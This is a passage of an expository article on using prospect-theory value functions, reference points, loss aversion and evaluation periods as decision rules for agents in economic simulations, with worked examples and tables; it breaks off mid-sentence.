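# Prospect-theory value functions as decision rules for simulated economic agents

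## What the value function is and why simulated agents are given it

Prospect theory describes how people choose between risky options. Its central part, the value function, is a formula that scores each outcome by its distance above or below some starting level and counts a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed it in *Prospect Theory* (1979) to describe how people actually choose, as an alternative to the standard economic account, in which only a person's final wealth matters. Researchers who simulate economies have since used the formula to determine the choices of artificial investors, households and farmers.

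Most of them work with agent-based models, which are simulations in which many separate agents follow rules and interact while the modeller observes the aggregate result. In Axtell and Farmer's survey, *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, the typical agent is a software object with its own data, such as an income, and its own rules of behaviour. A rule can be as broad as "seek greater utility" or as narrow as an instruction to cut prices by 5% when stock runs above target. The modeller doesn't program the aggregate outcome directly, so it depends heavily on these rules. Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Economic World Model*, call the way agents decide "a central modelling choice".

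An agent that chooses needs a state, a set of options, and a rule that scores the options. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Systems with Prospect-State Propagation*, give each simulated household a state that includes its wealth, debt and wage. In every period the household settles whether to work and what fraction of its funds to spend. De Castro, Teodoro and colleagues (2016), in *Expected Utility or Prospect Theory*, use a simpler agent, a trader who holds cash and shares in one company and can sell a fixed quantity, hold, or buy that quantity. If the trader owns $Q$ shares and orders $\theta$ more (a negative $\theta$ is a sale), and the price moves from $P_t$ to $P_{t+1}$, the trader's assets change by

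$$x = (P_{t+1} - P_t)(Q + \theta).$$

Suppose the trader owns 10 shares at a price of 50, trades 10 at a time, and expects the price to move to 56 or 45 with equal probability. Selling gives a certain change in wealth of 0. Holding gives +60 or −50, and buying gives +120 or −100. Which option the trader chooses depends on the scoring rule.

### Expected utility

Economists' usual rule is expected utility. It scores an option by the probability-weighted utility of final wealth: for a starting wealth $w$ and possible changes $x_i$ with probabilities $p_i$,

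$$U = \sum_i p_i\, u(w + x_i).$$

Kahneman and Tversky separate three assumptions in this rule as economists apply it: probabilities enter as plain multipliers, people add each outcome to what they already own before they judge it, and $u$ is concave, so each extra unit of wealth adds less utility than the one before. An agent with a concave $u$ is risk averse, which means it prefers a sure amount to any gamble with the same average.

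If the trader has a total wealth of 10,000 and $u$ is the logarithm, a common concave choice, the trader buys. The stakes are only about 100, and the logarithm is nearly a straight line over such a small range of wealth. The options therefore rank in the same order as their average profits, which are +10 for buying, +5 for holding and 0 for selling.

### Choices that final wealth cannot explain

Kahneman and Tversky gave short choice problems to students and university faculty, most of them in Israel, and counted the answers. They acknowledged that using hypothetical money was a weakness, but argued that field data and laboratory gambles for small stakes also had serious faults. The amounts were large compared with the median Israeli family's take-home income of about 3,000 pounds a month. Groups in Stockholm and Michigan gave essentially the same pattern of answers.

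In one problem, 95 people chose between a sure gain of 3,000 and an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. The gamble is worth 3,200 on average, yet 80% of them took the sure 3,000. When the same amounts and odds applied to losses, 92% took the gamble, although it loses more on average.

A concave utility of wealth explains the first answer but rules out the second, because a risk-averse agent should pay 3,000 to escape a gamble that loses 3,200 on average. A utility function of final wealth could fit both answers if it were concave above a person's current wealth and convex below it. But the curve would have to change shape at whatever wealth each respondent happens to have, which is close to saying that people value gains and losses rather than final wealth.

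Another pair of problems rules this out. The experimenters asked 70 people to imagine they had received 1,000 on top of whatever they owned, then to choose between a sure gain of 500 and an even chance of gaining 1,000. Of these, 84% took the sure gain. A separate group of 68 imagined receiving 2,000 and chose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. In this group, 69% gambled.

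The two problems are identical in final wealth, because in both the sure option leaves a person 1,500 above the original position and the gamble leaves the person 1,000 or 2,000 above it with equal probability. $u$ therefore assigns the same numbers to both problems, whatever its shape, and the two groups should have split in roughly the same way. The gap between 84% and 31% is too wide to be chance. People evidently ignored the bonus and judged the 500 and the 1,000 as gains in one problem and losses in the other.

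### The value function

From results like these Kahneman and Tversky built a function $v$ with three properties.

1. It applies to gains and losses measured from a reference point, not to final wealth.
2. It is generally concave for gains and commonly convex for losses, so that each further unit of gain or loss changes the score less than the one before. The usual name for this is diminishing sensitivity.
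3. It is steeper for losses than for gains, a property known as loss aversion.

Kahneman and Tversky motivated the first two properties of the value function by analogy with the senses. Water feels hot or cold depending on the temperature the hand is used to, and it is easier to tell a 3-degree change in room temperature from a 6-degree change than a 13-degree change from a 16-degree change. They based the third property on the observation that most people find an even chance of winning or losing the same sum distinctly unattractive, and more so as the sum grows.

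The words "generally" and "commonly" matter for anyone simulating households, because the usual shape of the curve has exceptions. A person who needs 60,000 to buy a house may place a very high value on the last few thousand, and a loss that would force a family to sell its home may hurt far more than its size suggests. Kahneman and Tversky also wrote that, strictly, the curve depends on a person's wealth, and they compared attitudes to money to a book with a different curve on each page, one for each level of assets. They judged a single curve a satisfactory approximation because small or even moderate differences in assets do not greatly alter people's preferences. A simulation that gives the same curve to a destitute household and a very rich one applies that approximation to much larger differences in assets.

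The 1979 paper described the curve's shape and gave no formula. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, supplied the one that modellers now use:

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\beta} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the gain or loss from the reference point. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the curvature for gains and for losses, and the loss-aversion coefficient $\lambda$ is the factor by which a loss outweighs a gain of the same size. The usual values are 0.88 for both exponents and 2.25 for $\lambda$, the medians from the 1992 experiment. With those values, four outcomes score as follows.

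| Change from the reference point | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 200 | $200^{0.88}$ | 105.9 |
| Gain of 100 | $100^{0.88}$ | 57.5 |
| No change | $0^{0.88}$ | 0 |
| Loss of 100 | $-2.25 \times 100^{0.88}$ | −129.5 |

The calculation doesn't include wealth, so "no change" scores 0 for a pauper and a millionaire alike. The first 100 of gain adds 57.5 to the score and the second adds only 48.4. This diminishing sensitivity is mild because an exponent of 0.88 gives a nearly straight line. A loss of 100 lowers the score 2.25 times as much as a gain of 100 raises it, which is by far the largest effect in the table.

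If each side of a coin counts for one half, an agent with this value function will risk losing 100 on a toss only if it can win at least 251. The logarithmic agent with wealth of 10,000 will take the same risk to win just over 101. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that the asymmetry they observed between losses and gains is "far too extreme" for income effects or decreasing risk aversion to explain.

The formula also changes the trader's decision. Holding leads to a gain of 60 or a loss of 50, which score 36.7 and −70.4 and average −16.8. Buying averages −31.0 and selling scores 0, so the trader sells. The logarithmic trader, with the same prices and expectations, buys.

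The curve matches the majority's choices in the 1979 pair of problems with bonuses. A sure gain of 500 scores 237 and a 50% chance of 1,000 scores 218, so the agent takes the sure gain. For losses the signs reverse and the agent gambles. The curve fails on the choice between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. The sure gain scores 1,148 and the gamble 1,183, so the agent gambles, whereas four in five people took the sure gain. When the same amounts are losses, the agent takes the sure loss, whereas most people gambled. Kahneman and Tversky attributed people's answers to these last two problems mainly to the pull of certainty. Their theory captures it with decision weights, numbers that replace the probabilities when an agent adds up the scores. A modeller who uses the value function with ordinary probabilities has therefore adopted only part of the theory.

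### Why modellers use it

The obvious reason to give simulated agents this value function is realism. De Castro and colleagues reason that if real investors behave as prospect theory describes, a market of such agents should produce prices closer to the historical record than a market of conventional traders. This hypothesis about the whole market does not follow from the choice problems alone, because a market might cancel out individual quirks, or competition might drive out the people who have them.

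Economists have long defended the assumption of rationality, and Tversky and Kahneman respond to two of their arguments. The first is that only rational behaviour survives competition. They answered that people can spend a lifetime in a competitive environment and still respond to how a choice is worded. The second is that a theory without rationality would be chaotic and intractable. They answered that human choices are orderly even when they are not rational, and the value function, a formula with three parameters, is good evidence for this. Their first answer is harder to settle with a questionnaire, and a simulated market is one place to examine it.

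Convenience is another reason, though a smaller one than it might seem. Axtell and Farmer suggest that rationality has remained the default in economic theory largely because it keeps the mathematics solvable. In a simulation, simple rules have the advantage, since they take almost no computation, while full rationality in a complicated environment can take more than is feasible. The value function is not such a simple rule, because an agent that uses it must still list every outcome of every option, with probabilities, as an expected-utility agent must. It is convenient because it can replace a utility function without other changes to the agent. De Castro and colleagues, for example, took a standard design for a utility-maximising agent, replaced the utility score with a prospect-theory score, and left the rest of the design alone.

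Axtell and Farmer list prospect theory among the behavioural rules that modellers have built into agents. Some modellers use it only for particular decisions. *A Decision-Making Framework for New Member Integration in Renewable Energy Communities* (2026) applies the 1992 function only to long-term choices under uncertain electricity prices, with expected utility as the baseline for comparison. According to *Modelling Socio-Psychological Drivers of Land Management Intensity* (2026), many agent-based models of land use are still based on economic rationality. The paper's remedy draws on a psychological theory of attitudes and social norms rather than on prospect theory.

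### The stage before the formula

Prospect theory describes how people choose, not how they should choose, and Kahneman and Tversky expected those choices to be inconsistent at times. The theory divides a choice into two stages. In the first, which the 1979 paper calls editing and the 1992 paper calls framing, a person forms a picture of the options by settling what counts as a gain or a loss, which outcomes to combine, which shared features to ignore, and which small differences to round away. In the second, valuation, the person scores the options and picks one. The formula covers only valuation. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that "no formal theory of framing is available", although they thought researchers had learned a fair amount about its rules. This gap matters because a person's choice can depend on the order in which they simplify the options. In an example from 1979, one option offers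 a 20% chance of 500 and a 49% chance of 101, and the other a 15% chance of 500 and a 51% chance of 99. Someone who first rounds both smaller prizes to a 50% chance of 100 will see the first option as clearly better, while someone who doesn't round has to weigh the two options against each other.

People answering a questionnaire frame the options themselves, but for a program the modeller has to write that stage. De Castro and colleagues found the original editing stage too poorly defined to program, so they used a later variant of the theory that needs no separate editing and constructed the prospects (the options, each described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities) themselves. They assumed that the next price follows a bell curve, divided the range of possible prices into small steps, and assigned one prospect to each of the three orders. Their equation for $x$ contains further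 framing decisions. It measures gains and losses from the value of the trader's assets just before the order, counts them one trading round at a time, and leaves out anything the trader might own besides cash and that one share. The value function does not determine these choices, and a different starting level or a longer interval would produce different scores.

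## Deciding what counts as a gain or a loss

Before a program can apply the value function, the modeller must choose the reference level from which the agent measures changes, whether the agent subtracts a cost from the return it buys, and how long the agent waits before totalling the result. Any of these choices can turn a positive score negative while prices and parameters stay the same.

### Candidates for the reference point

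*Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an investor buys a share at 300, and the price rises to 400 and then falls to 350. The share is up 50 from the purchase price, which scores +31.3 with the 1992 parameters, but down 50 from the peak, which scores −70.4.

The reference point also affects what the investor does next. Suppose the price will move to 325 or 375 with equal probability, and the investor can sell now at 350 or hold.

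| Reference point | Score if the investor sells | Average score if the investor holds | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price, 300 | 31.3 | 30.8 | Sell |
| Past peak, 400 | −70.4 | −69.4 | Hold |
| Current price, 350 | 0 | −10.6 | Sell |

With a reference of 300 or 400, both possible prices lie on the same side of it. Only the curve's mild curvature matters then, so the options differ by a point or less. With a reference of 350, the investor might gain or lose, so loss aversion applies and the options differ by more than ten points. An agent with this value function is far more cautious when its reference lies among the possible outcomes than when it lies well to one side.

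Modellers have at least seven references to choose from.

| Reference | What the program must store | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | Current holdings | Earlier gains and losses have no effect on the next choice |
| Last period's wealth | One past value | An agent that has just lost 100 still counts itself 100 down when it chooses |
| Purchase price | A price for each holding | The modeller needs a further rule for shares bought at several prices |
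| Past peak | The highest price so far | Only a new record counts as a gain |
| Peers' income | Other agents' incomes | If everyone's income rises by the same amount, nobody gains |
| Aspiration level | A target | The modeller has to supply the number |
| Expectations | The agent's forecast of its own outcomes | Good news that the agent expected is not a gain |

Kahneman and Tversky mostly used the status quo as the reference point, though they allowed that an expectation or an aspiration could replace it. In a 1991 paper, Tversky and Kahneman added norms and comparisons with other people. The economist Harry Markowitz had faced the problem of choosing a reference point in 1952, when he proposed a theory that measured gains from a person's customary wealth. He wrote that "it would be convenient if I had a formula" for working out customary wealth when it differed from present wealth, but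 he had none. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu quote this remark in *Searching for the Reference Point* (2020) and argue that the lack of such a rule makes theories of this kind impossible to test rigorously.

If a modeller can pick the reference point after seeing the data, the model can fit almost any behaviour. Economists have explained the high returns on shares by letting investors' reference points move with the market, and investors' reluctance to sell at a loss by holding the reference point fixed at the purchase price. A simulation that reproduces both patterns by switching from one reference point to the other explains very little.

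### The agent's own expectations

Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, tried to remove this freedom by deriving the reference from the agent's situation. In their model a person cares about what they consume and also about how it compares with what they expected:

$$u(c \mid r) = m(c) + \mu\big(m(c) - m(r)\big).$$

Here $c$ is the outcome, $r$ is the reference, $m$ is ordinary utility, and $\mu$ is a function with the same properties as the value function. When there are several goods, the person makes the comparison for each good separately and adds the results.

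Expectations are usually uncertain, so the reference can be a whole set of possible outcomes. If $F$ is the distribution of actual outcomes and $G$ the distribution the person expected, the utility is

$$U(F \mid G) = \iint u(c \mid r)\, dG(r)\, dF(c).$$

The person compares each possible outcome with each outcome they thought possible, and weights each comparison by the probabilities of the two outcomes. Someone who expected an even chance of 0 or 100 and receives 50 has a gain of 50 relative to 0 and a loss of 50 relative to 100. If $\mu$ is the value function used so far, the two comparisons average −19.5. If $m$ is the amount of money, total utility is 50 − 19.5 = 30.5.

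Kőszegi and Rabin measure gains and losses from what a person expected rather than from the status quo. They count a salary of 50,000 as a loss of 10,000 for an employee who expected 60,000, even though it is a gain of 50,000 over having no salary. They also give the example of someone who misses a concert she expected to attend. A theory based on the status quo implies that she feels no different from a person who never planned to go, because missing the concert leaves both of them at the status quo.

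The model derives the agent's expectations by assuming that people predict their own behaviour correctly. This is circular, since the agent's plan determines its expectations, the expectations set the reference, and the reference affects which plan is best. Kőszegi and Rabin call a plan a personal equilibrium if the agent still wants to carry it out after coming to expect it. A program can search for one by setting the reference to the outcomes each plan would produce and discarding the plan if some other action then scores higher. If several plans survive, the agent follows the one with the highest expected utility.

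A simpler version scores each option against its own possible outcomes, assuming that expectations adjust as soon as the agent chooses. *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* (Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a worker who must decide how many tasks to do before learning whether each pays 0.30 or 0.10, with equal probability. In a quarter of the comparisons the worker gets the high rate after expecting the low one, in another quarter the reverse happens, and in the rest the two rates match. With a straight-line $\mu$, the uncertainty therefore lowers the value of each task by $0.25(\lambda - 1)$ times the gap in pay. The average rate is 0.20, but with $\lambda = 2.25$ the task is worth only 0.1375 to the worker. With $\lambda = 0.5$, which describes a person who weighs gains more than losses, it is worth 0.225.

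If nothing is uncertain, the agent gets exactly what it expected, so the comparison adds nothing and the agent maximises $m$. Agents given this rule in a world without risk will therefore behave as ordinary utility maximisers. Kőszegi and Rabin set the reference to the expectations a person held in the recent past, so someone who learns five minutes beforehand that a long-awaited 100 won't arrive still feels the loss. They acknowledge that deciding what counts as recent takes judgement, so the modeller has to make that choice.

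### References that move

A reference that never changes makes little sense for a household that a simulation follows for decades. One simple remedy is to let it move part of the way towards each new outcome:

$$R_{t+1} = R_t + \theta\,(P_t - R_t).$$

$R_t$ is the reference, $P_t$ is the latest price, wealth or income, and $\theta$ is the speed at which the reference adjusts, between 0 and 1. If $\theta = 0$, the reference stays at the purchase price, and if $\theta = 1$, it is always the latest price.

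Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2006), in *Reference Point Adaptation*, estimated how far people's references move. They told 138 finance students to imagine a share bought at 30 dollars that had risen to 36 a month ago, and asked what price today would make them just as happy as that rise had. The average answer was 40.24. If equal happiness means an equal gain of 6 dollars, the reference had moved up to 34.24, which is 4.24 of the 6 dollars. Another 141 students imagined a fall to 24 and named the price that would make them just as sad. Their average answer of 21.49 implies that the reference had moved down by only 2.51. In the formula, $\theta$ is about 0.71 after a gain and 0.42 after a loss.

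They then ran a version with real money, in which 100 students named the lowest price they would accept for a share before its next random move. The share had risen from 20 dollars to 26 or fallen to 14. This time the reference had moved by 5.75 dollars after the gain and 5.13 after the loss, nearly the full 6-dollar change in both cases. These figures depend on an assumed value function with an exponent of 0.2, which the researchers chose because some answers matched no reference when the exponent was near 0.88. I would therefore put little weight on the exact speeds. The asymmetry is better supported, since Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2007), in *A Cross-Cultural Study of Reference Point Adaptation*, found more movement after gains than after equal losses in China, Korea and the United States.

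Baucells, Weber and Welfens (2007), in *Reference Point Formation Over Time*, asked for the reference point more directly. They showed 63 invented price paths to 55 students in Mannheim, who named, for each path, the selling price at which they would feel neither happy nor unhappy. The purchase price had a weight of about 47% in their answers, the average price since purchase about 30%, and the current price about 24%. The past peak had almost no influence of its own. In the published version, *Reference-Point Formation and Updating*, the weights on the intermediate prices do not fade with age. This is evidence against the formula above, in which each price matters less as newer ones arrive.

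The two sets of estimates give opposite results for the share that rose from 300 to 400 and fell back to 350. If the adjustment speeds that Arkes and colleagues measured with questionnaires also hold for larger moves, the reference point rises to about 371 at the peak, so a price of 350 is a loss of 21 and scores −32. The weights estimated by Baucells and colleagues put the reference point near 330, so the same price is a gain of 20 and scores +14. A modeller has no strong reason to prefer either set, so the safest course is to run the simulation with both and see whether the aggregate result changes.

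*Dynamic Trading with Reference Point Adaptation and Loss Aversion* works out the best shareholding for a loss-averse investor whose reference point adapts. Plotted against the investor's earlier gains or losses, this holding forms a lopsided V, and the slopes of both arms depend directly on how fast the reference point moves.

### Which reference people use

Baillon and colleagues compared six rules for setting the reference point. They gave 139 students and employees of the Technical University of Moldova 70 choices between gambles. Each person had a one-in-three chance of playing one of their choices for real, and the largest prizes were about a week's average salary. The researchers estimated each person's value function, decision weights and reference rule together.

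In an example from Baillon and colleagues, option A gives an even chance of 100 or 0, and option B gives a 25% chance of 75 and a 75% chance of 25. Under the MaxMin rule, which might suit a cautious person, the reference point is the most they can be sure of getting. That is 25, because B never pays less. Under the MinMax rule, which might suit a bold person, it is the smaller of the two options' best prizes, 75. With unweighted probabilities and the 1992 value function, the two rules lead to different choices.

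| Reference rule | Reference | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | 28.8 | 23.9 | A |
| MaxMin | 25 | 3.2 | 7.8 | B |
| MinMax | 75 | −41.8 | −52.8 | A |

The status quo and MaxMin each described about 30% of the participants. About 20% behaved as if they compared each gamble with its own possible outcomes, the simpler version of the expectations rule. MinMax described 10%, the gamble's average 6%, and its most likely prize 1%. When the researchers left decision weights out of the rules that depend on each gamble, the share who compared each gamble with its own outcomes fell to 10%, and MaxMin's share rose to 44%.

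These results favour a simple reference point, but expectations had little chance to affect choices in this setting. People chose between gambles on a screen and had no time to get used to the prospect of a particular prize. As Baillon and colleagues acknowledge, Kőszegi and Rabin intended the simpler version for choices made long before the outcome. Every prize was also positive, so anyone who used the status quo as a reference point could not face a loss.

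Experiments on work test the role of expectations more directly. Campos-Mercade and colleagues built on a design that Abeler, Falk, Goette and Huffman published in 2011. They asked 500 people at a laboratory in San Diego how many rows of blurry Greek text they would transcribe. Participants had a 50% chance of earning $0.20 a row. Otherwise, they would get a fixed payment regardless of how much they transcribed. In one condition, they had a 45% chance of getting $20 and a 5% chance of getting nothing. In the other, they had a 5% chance of getting $20 and a 45% chance of getting nothing.

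An agent that measures gains and losses from the status quo ignores the fixed payment, because work cannot affect it, but an agent that measures from its expectations takes the payment into account. If the second agent will probably get a fixed 20 dollars instead of its piecework earnings, it would see 6 dollars from piecework as a shortfall, which it can reduce by working more. People chose about 26% more work when the high payment was likely, which reproduced the 2011 finding.

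The researchers first measured each person's $\lambda$ by comparing how much work they offered at fixed and at uncertain rates with the same average. Of the 453 people for whom this was possible, 71% were loss averse and 29% were gain-seeking, with a median $\lambda$ of 1.66. Individual estimates were rough, and for half the people the data could not rule out that they were neither. The theory implies that gain-seeking people should work less when the high payment is likely. On average they worked slightly more, though the increase was smaller than among loss-averse people.

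In a second experiment, 1,024 people in Bonn received an object, such as a thermos or a USB stick, and could swap it for another. Some knew there was a 50% chance of a forced swap whatever they chose, so if they tried to keep their object, they couldn't know which one they would end up with. A loss-averse person who measures gains and losses from expectations dislikes that uncertainty and should swap more readily, while a gain-seeking person should swap less.

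On average the forced swap had no effect, and 38% of people swapped with or without it. This average hid opposite reactions, though taken alone it looks like a clear failure for expectations. The effect rose by about 22 percentage points for each additional point of $\lambda$, which the researchers had estimated beforehand with a different pair of objects. For the gain-seeking quarter of the sample, the effect was negative. However, it changed sign at a $\lambda$ of about 1.5, not at 1 as the theory predicts, and Campos-Mercade and colleagues think that the status quo, attention or anchoring may also play a part.

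A simulated population in which every agent has the same $\lambda$ can respond to news about the future in a way that no real population would. The gain-seeking share may also be larger outside the laboratory, since Chapman and co-workers found up to 59% in the general population. A modeller also cannot safely measure $\lambda$ in one activity and use it in another. In the San Diego sample, estimates from gambles correlated only weakly with estimates from work (0.09) and did not help predict who responded to the fixed payment.

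Many taxi drivers choose when to stop for the day, so their hours offer evidence from outside the laboratory. In 1997 Camerer, Babcock, Loewenstein and Thaler found that New York drivers worked fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour, as if they went home once they reached a daily income target. Farber (2008), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply*, found that a driver's target would have to vary a great deal from day to day, and that most shifts ended before the driver reached it. Farber (2014), in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, used every New York cab trip from 2009 to 2013 and found that drivers tended to work more when hourly earnings rose, whether or not they could have anticipated the rise.

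Kőszegi and Rabin offered a way to reconcile target earning with ordinary economics. In their model, an unexpectedly good morning makes a driver more likely to stop, while an expected good day makes them more likely to turn up and keep working. The 2014 result fits only one of these two predictions. Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, found that drivers cut their work in response to recent earnings and much less in response to earnings from earlier in the shift, which suggests that the reference point adjusts to earnings during the day. *Taxi Drivers’ Response to Cancellations and No-Shows* treated lost bookings in Singapore as bad luck and found responses in line with income targets. Overall, a target that stays fixed all day looks like a poor rule for a simulated worker, and one that adapts within hours looks better.

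### Setting costs against returns

A project costs 100 and returns 150. If the agent nets the two amounts, it scores the gain of 50 as +31.3. If it scores them separately, it gets −129.5 for the cost and +82.2 for the return, a total of −47.3. An agent that nets accepts any profitable project, while one that scores separately rejects every project that returns less than 251 for each 100 spent.

Separate scoring gives absurd results if a modeller applies it to every trade. A household that counts the price of bread as a loss will buy bread only if it is worth at least two and a half times the price, and a shop that counts the stock it sells as a loss will hardly ever sell. Kőszegi and Rabin argue that merchants don't regard intended sales as a loss of inventory, and buyers don't regard intended spending as a loss. Buyers do feel a loss when they pay more than they expected or fail to make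 a purchase they had planned. Someone who expects to pay 100 and pays 120 has lost 20, which scores −31.4.

Richard Thaler's idea of mental accounting helps to show when it is reasonable to net outcomes and when to count them separately. People sort their money into separate accounts, and they net amounts within an account more readily than between accounts. Arkes and colleagues illustrate this with parking fines. With the 1992 parameters, two fines of 50 score −140.7 if the driver counts them separately and −129.5 if they count as one loss of 100. For gains, counting separately gives the higher score, 62.5 for two gains of 50 compared with 57.5 for one of 100.

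Netting the cost against the return is the better assumption when the agent pays the cost to get the return and the two belong to one transaction, as when a farmer buys seed every spring to sell the crop. The traders in de Castro and colleagues' model do this. When they buy shares, the value of the shares offsets the cash spent, and only the later price change counts as a gain or loss. Scoring the two separately is better when the cost comes as a surprise or when the agent settles the account before the return arrives. A farmer who pays for an irrigation system this year and benefits over the next ten may well feel the payment as a loss, particularly if the model closes the farm's accounts every year.

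### How often the agent closes the account

Suppose an agent's wealth rises by 100 in one period and falls by 100 in the next. If the agent scores each period separately, measuring from its wealth at the start of that period, it gets +57.5 and then −129.5, a total of −72. If it scores only the overall change, it gets 0, because its wealth ends where it began. The time between scorings is called the evaluation period. Agents that evaluate more often record more losses, because wealth is more likely to have fallen over a short interval than over a long one.

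The economist Paul Samuelson made famous a bet that shows how much this matters. It pays 200 on one side of a coin and loses 100 on the other. For a single toss the agent's score is

$$0.5 \times 105.9 - 0.5 \times 129.5 = -11.8,$$

so it refuses, although the bet gains 50 on average. Two tosses can end in a gain of 400 with probability one quarter, a gain of 100 with probability one half, or a loss of 200 with probability one quarter. If the agent waits for both tosses before it scores them, the total is

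$$0.25 \times 194.9 + 0.5 \times 57.5 - 0.25 \times 238.3 = +17.9,$$

and it accepts. If it scores after each toss and resets, the two tosses are worth twice −11.8, or −23.6, and it refuses them as well. The money and the odds are identical in each case.

The same reasoning applies to the length of a simulation step. Take an investment that gains on average $\mu$ per month, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and assume that the monthly changes are independent and follow a bell curve. Over $n$ months the average gain grows to $n\mu$, but the standard deviation grows only to $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. If the exponents are 1, so that only loss aversion matters, the agent's score is the average gain minus an extra penalty for losses:

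$$S_n = n\mu - (\lambda - 1)\,L_n, \qquad L_n = \sigma\sqrt{n}\;\varphi(z) - n\mu\,\Phi(-z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}.$$

$L_n$ is the average loss, counting outcomes above zero as zero loss, and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. With $\lambda = 2.25$, the score is positive only if $z$ exceeds about 0.32. Waiting longer raises $z$, so an agent that waits long enough accepts any investment with a positive average gain.

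Suppose an investment of 100 gains 0.5 a month on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If the agent adds up its gains and losses about every ten and a half months, the investment's expected value under its value function is zero.

| Account closes | Score at each closing | Total over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every trading day | −0.5 | −127 |
| Every month | −1.7 | −20 |
| Every year | +0.6 | +0.6 |

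If a modeller shortens the time step from a year to a month and lets agents evaluate their gains and losses at every step, agents who were willing to invest become unwilling, even though their preference parameters haven't changed. The remedy is to make the evaluation period a separate parameter, measured in calendar time, so that an agent can trade every day but evaluate its gains and losses once a year.

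Economists call loss aversion combined with frequent evaluation myopic loss aversion, and Benartzi and Thaler used it in 1995 to explain why shares have earned so much more than bonds. Gneezy and Potters tested it in 1997 with a bet that returned a profit of 250% with probability one third and otherwise lost the whole stake. Over nine rounds, some participants decided and saw results every round, and others did so only every third round. In *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024) calculate that a stake of 100 scores −2.2 over one round and +4.3 over three, using decision weights and a $\lambda$ of 1.6. With a $\lambda$ of 2.25, three rounds still score better than one, but both scores are negative, so the evaluation period doesn't always change the decision.

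The people who saw results less often invested more, as the theory implies. But a much more expensive study by Beshears and colleagues in 2017 replaced the all-or-nothing bet with returns of +25% and −10%, let gains compound, and found no reliable effect. Schwaiger and colleagues suspected that this study had changed too many things at once and that most earlier studies were too small to detect a weaker effect. They preregistered a larger experiment with students from two universities in the Netherlands and Austria, and varied the size of the returns, the compounding and the investment horizon separately. People who evaluated their investments less often invested more in every condition, and the result held across more than 10,000 ways of analysing the data.

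This is good evidence that the evaluation period affects real investors in the direction the formula implies. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the period alone, because the participants who saw fewer results also had to commit their money for three rounds at a time, and commitment may encourage people to think further ahead. A simulated agent that can sell at any moment makes no such commitment, even if it checks its account only once a year.

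## Choosing the curve and its parameters

Once the reference point and evaluation period define a gain or loss, the modeller has to choose a formula for $v$ and its parameter values. Many modellers copy both from the 1992 paper. The formula has some odd properties that matter more in a simulation than in a questionnaire, and the parameter values come from the choices of 25 students.

### Power, linear and exponential curves

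*Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 estimates of prospect-theory parameters from 166 papers. Of these estimates, 82% came from fitting a power curve, 12% from an exponential curve and 6% from a straight line.

| Form | Score of a gain of size $x$ | Score of a loss of size $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Power | $x^{\alpha}$ | $-\lambda x^{\beta}$ |
| Linear | $x$ | $-\lambda x$ |
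| Exponential | $(1 - e^{-ax})/a$ | $-\lambda(1 - e^{-bx})/b$ |

In the exponential form, $a$ sets how quickly the curve flattens for gains, and $b$ sets how quickly it flattens for losses. The linear form keeps loss aversion but drops diminishing sensitivity, so with unweighted probabilities a linear agent is indifferent between a sure gain of 500 and a 50% chance of gaining 1,000. The next table gives the score per unit of gain for gains of different sizes, with an exponent of 0.88 in the power form and $a = 0.001$ in the exponential form.

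| Size of the gain | Power | Linear | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.74 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.001 |

The power and exponential curves differ most for very small and very large amounts. The slope of the power curve is $\alpha x^{\alpha - 1}$, and since $\alpha - 1$ is negative, the slope rises without limit as $x$ approaches zero, so tiny changes count heavily. The effect is mild with an exponent of 0.88 but drastic with 0.40, which is about the average for European farmers. With 0.40, a hundred separate gains of 1 score 100 in total, while a single gain of 100 scores 6.3. An agent that scores every small price movement this way will react to noise that an agent with a linear curve would hardly register. An optimization routine that follows the slope of the score can also fail at the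 reference point, because the slope there isn't finite. Replacing the curve with a short straight segment around zero fixes this. The exponential curve doesn't need this fix, because its slope at zero is 1 for gains and $\lambda$ for losses.

The power curve keeps rising at large stakes. Tversky and Kahneman chose it because when they multiplied the amounts in a gamble by a constant, the sure sum that people valued as much as the gamble rose by roughly the same factor, as it would under a power curve. For gains, the sure sums rose a little more slowly than the prizes. The largest prize was 400 dollars, so a modeller who applies the curve to a farm's annual income assumes that this pattern continues far beyond the data.

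The exponential curve has a ceiling. With $a = 0.001$, no gain can score more than 1,000, and if $b$ is also 0.001 and $\lambda$ is 2.25, the agent refuses any coin toss that risks more than 588, however large the prize. The parameters $a$ and $b$ are rates per unit of money, so they suit only the stakes at which researchers measured them. The exponential estimates that Imai and colleagues pooled average 0.05. An agent with that value gives a gain of 100 a score of 19.9 and a gain of 100,000 a score of 20. It might do well in a laboratory with small prizes but would be unsuitable as a simulated household.

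The choice of curve also determines how much an agent trades. Suppose each share will gain 3 or lose 1 with equal probability, and the agent measures from its current wealth. With a power curve and equal exponents, the score of $\theta$ shares is

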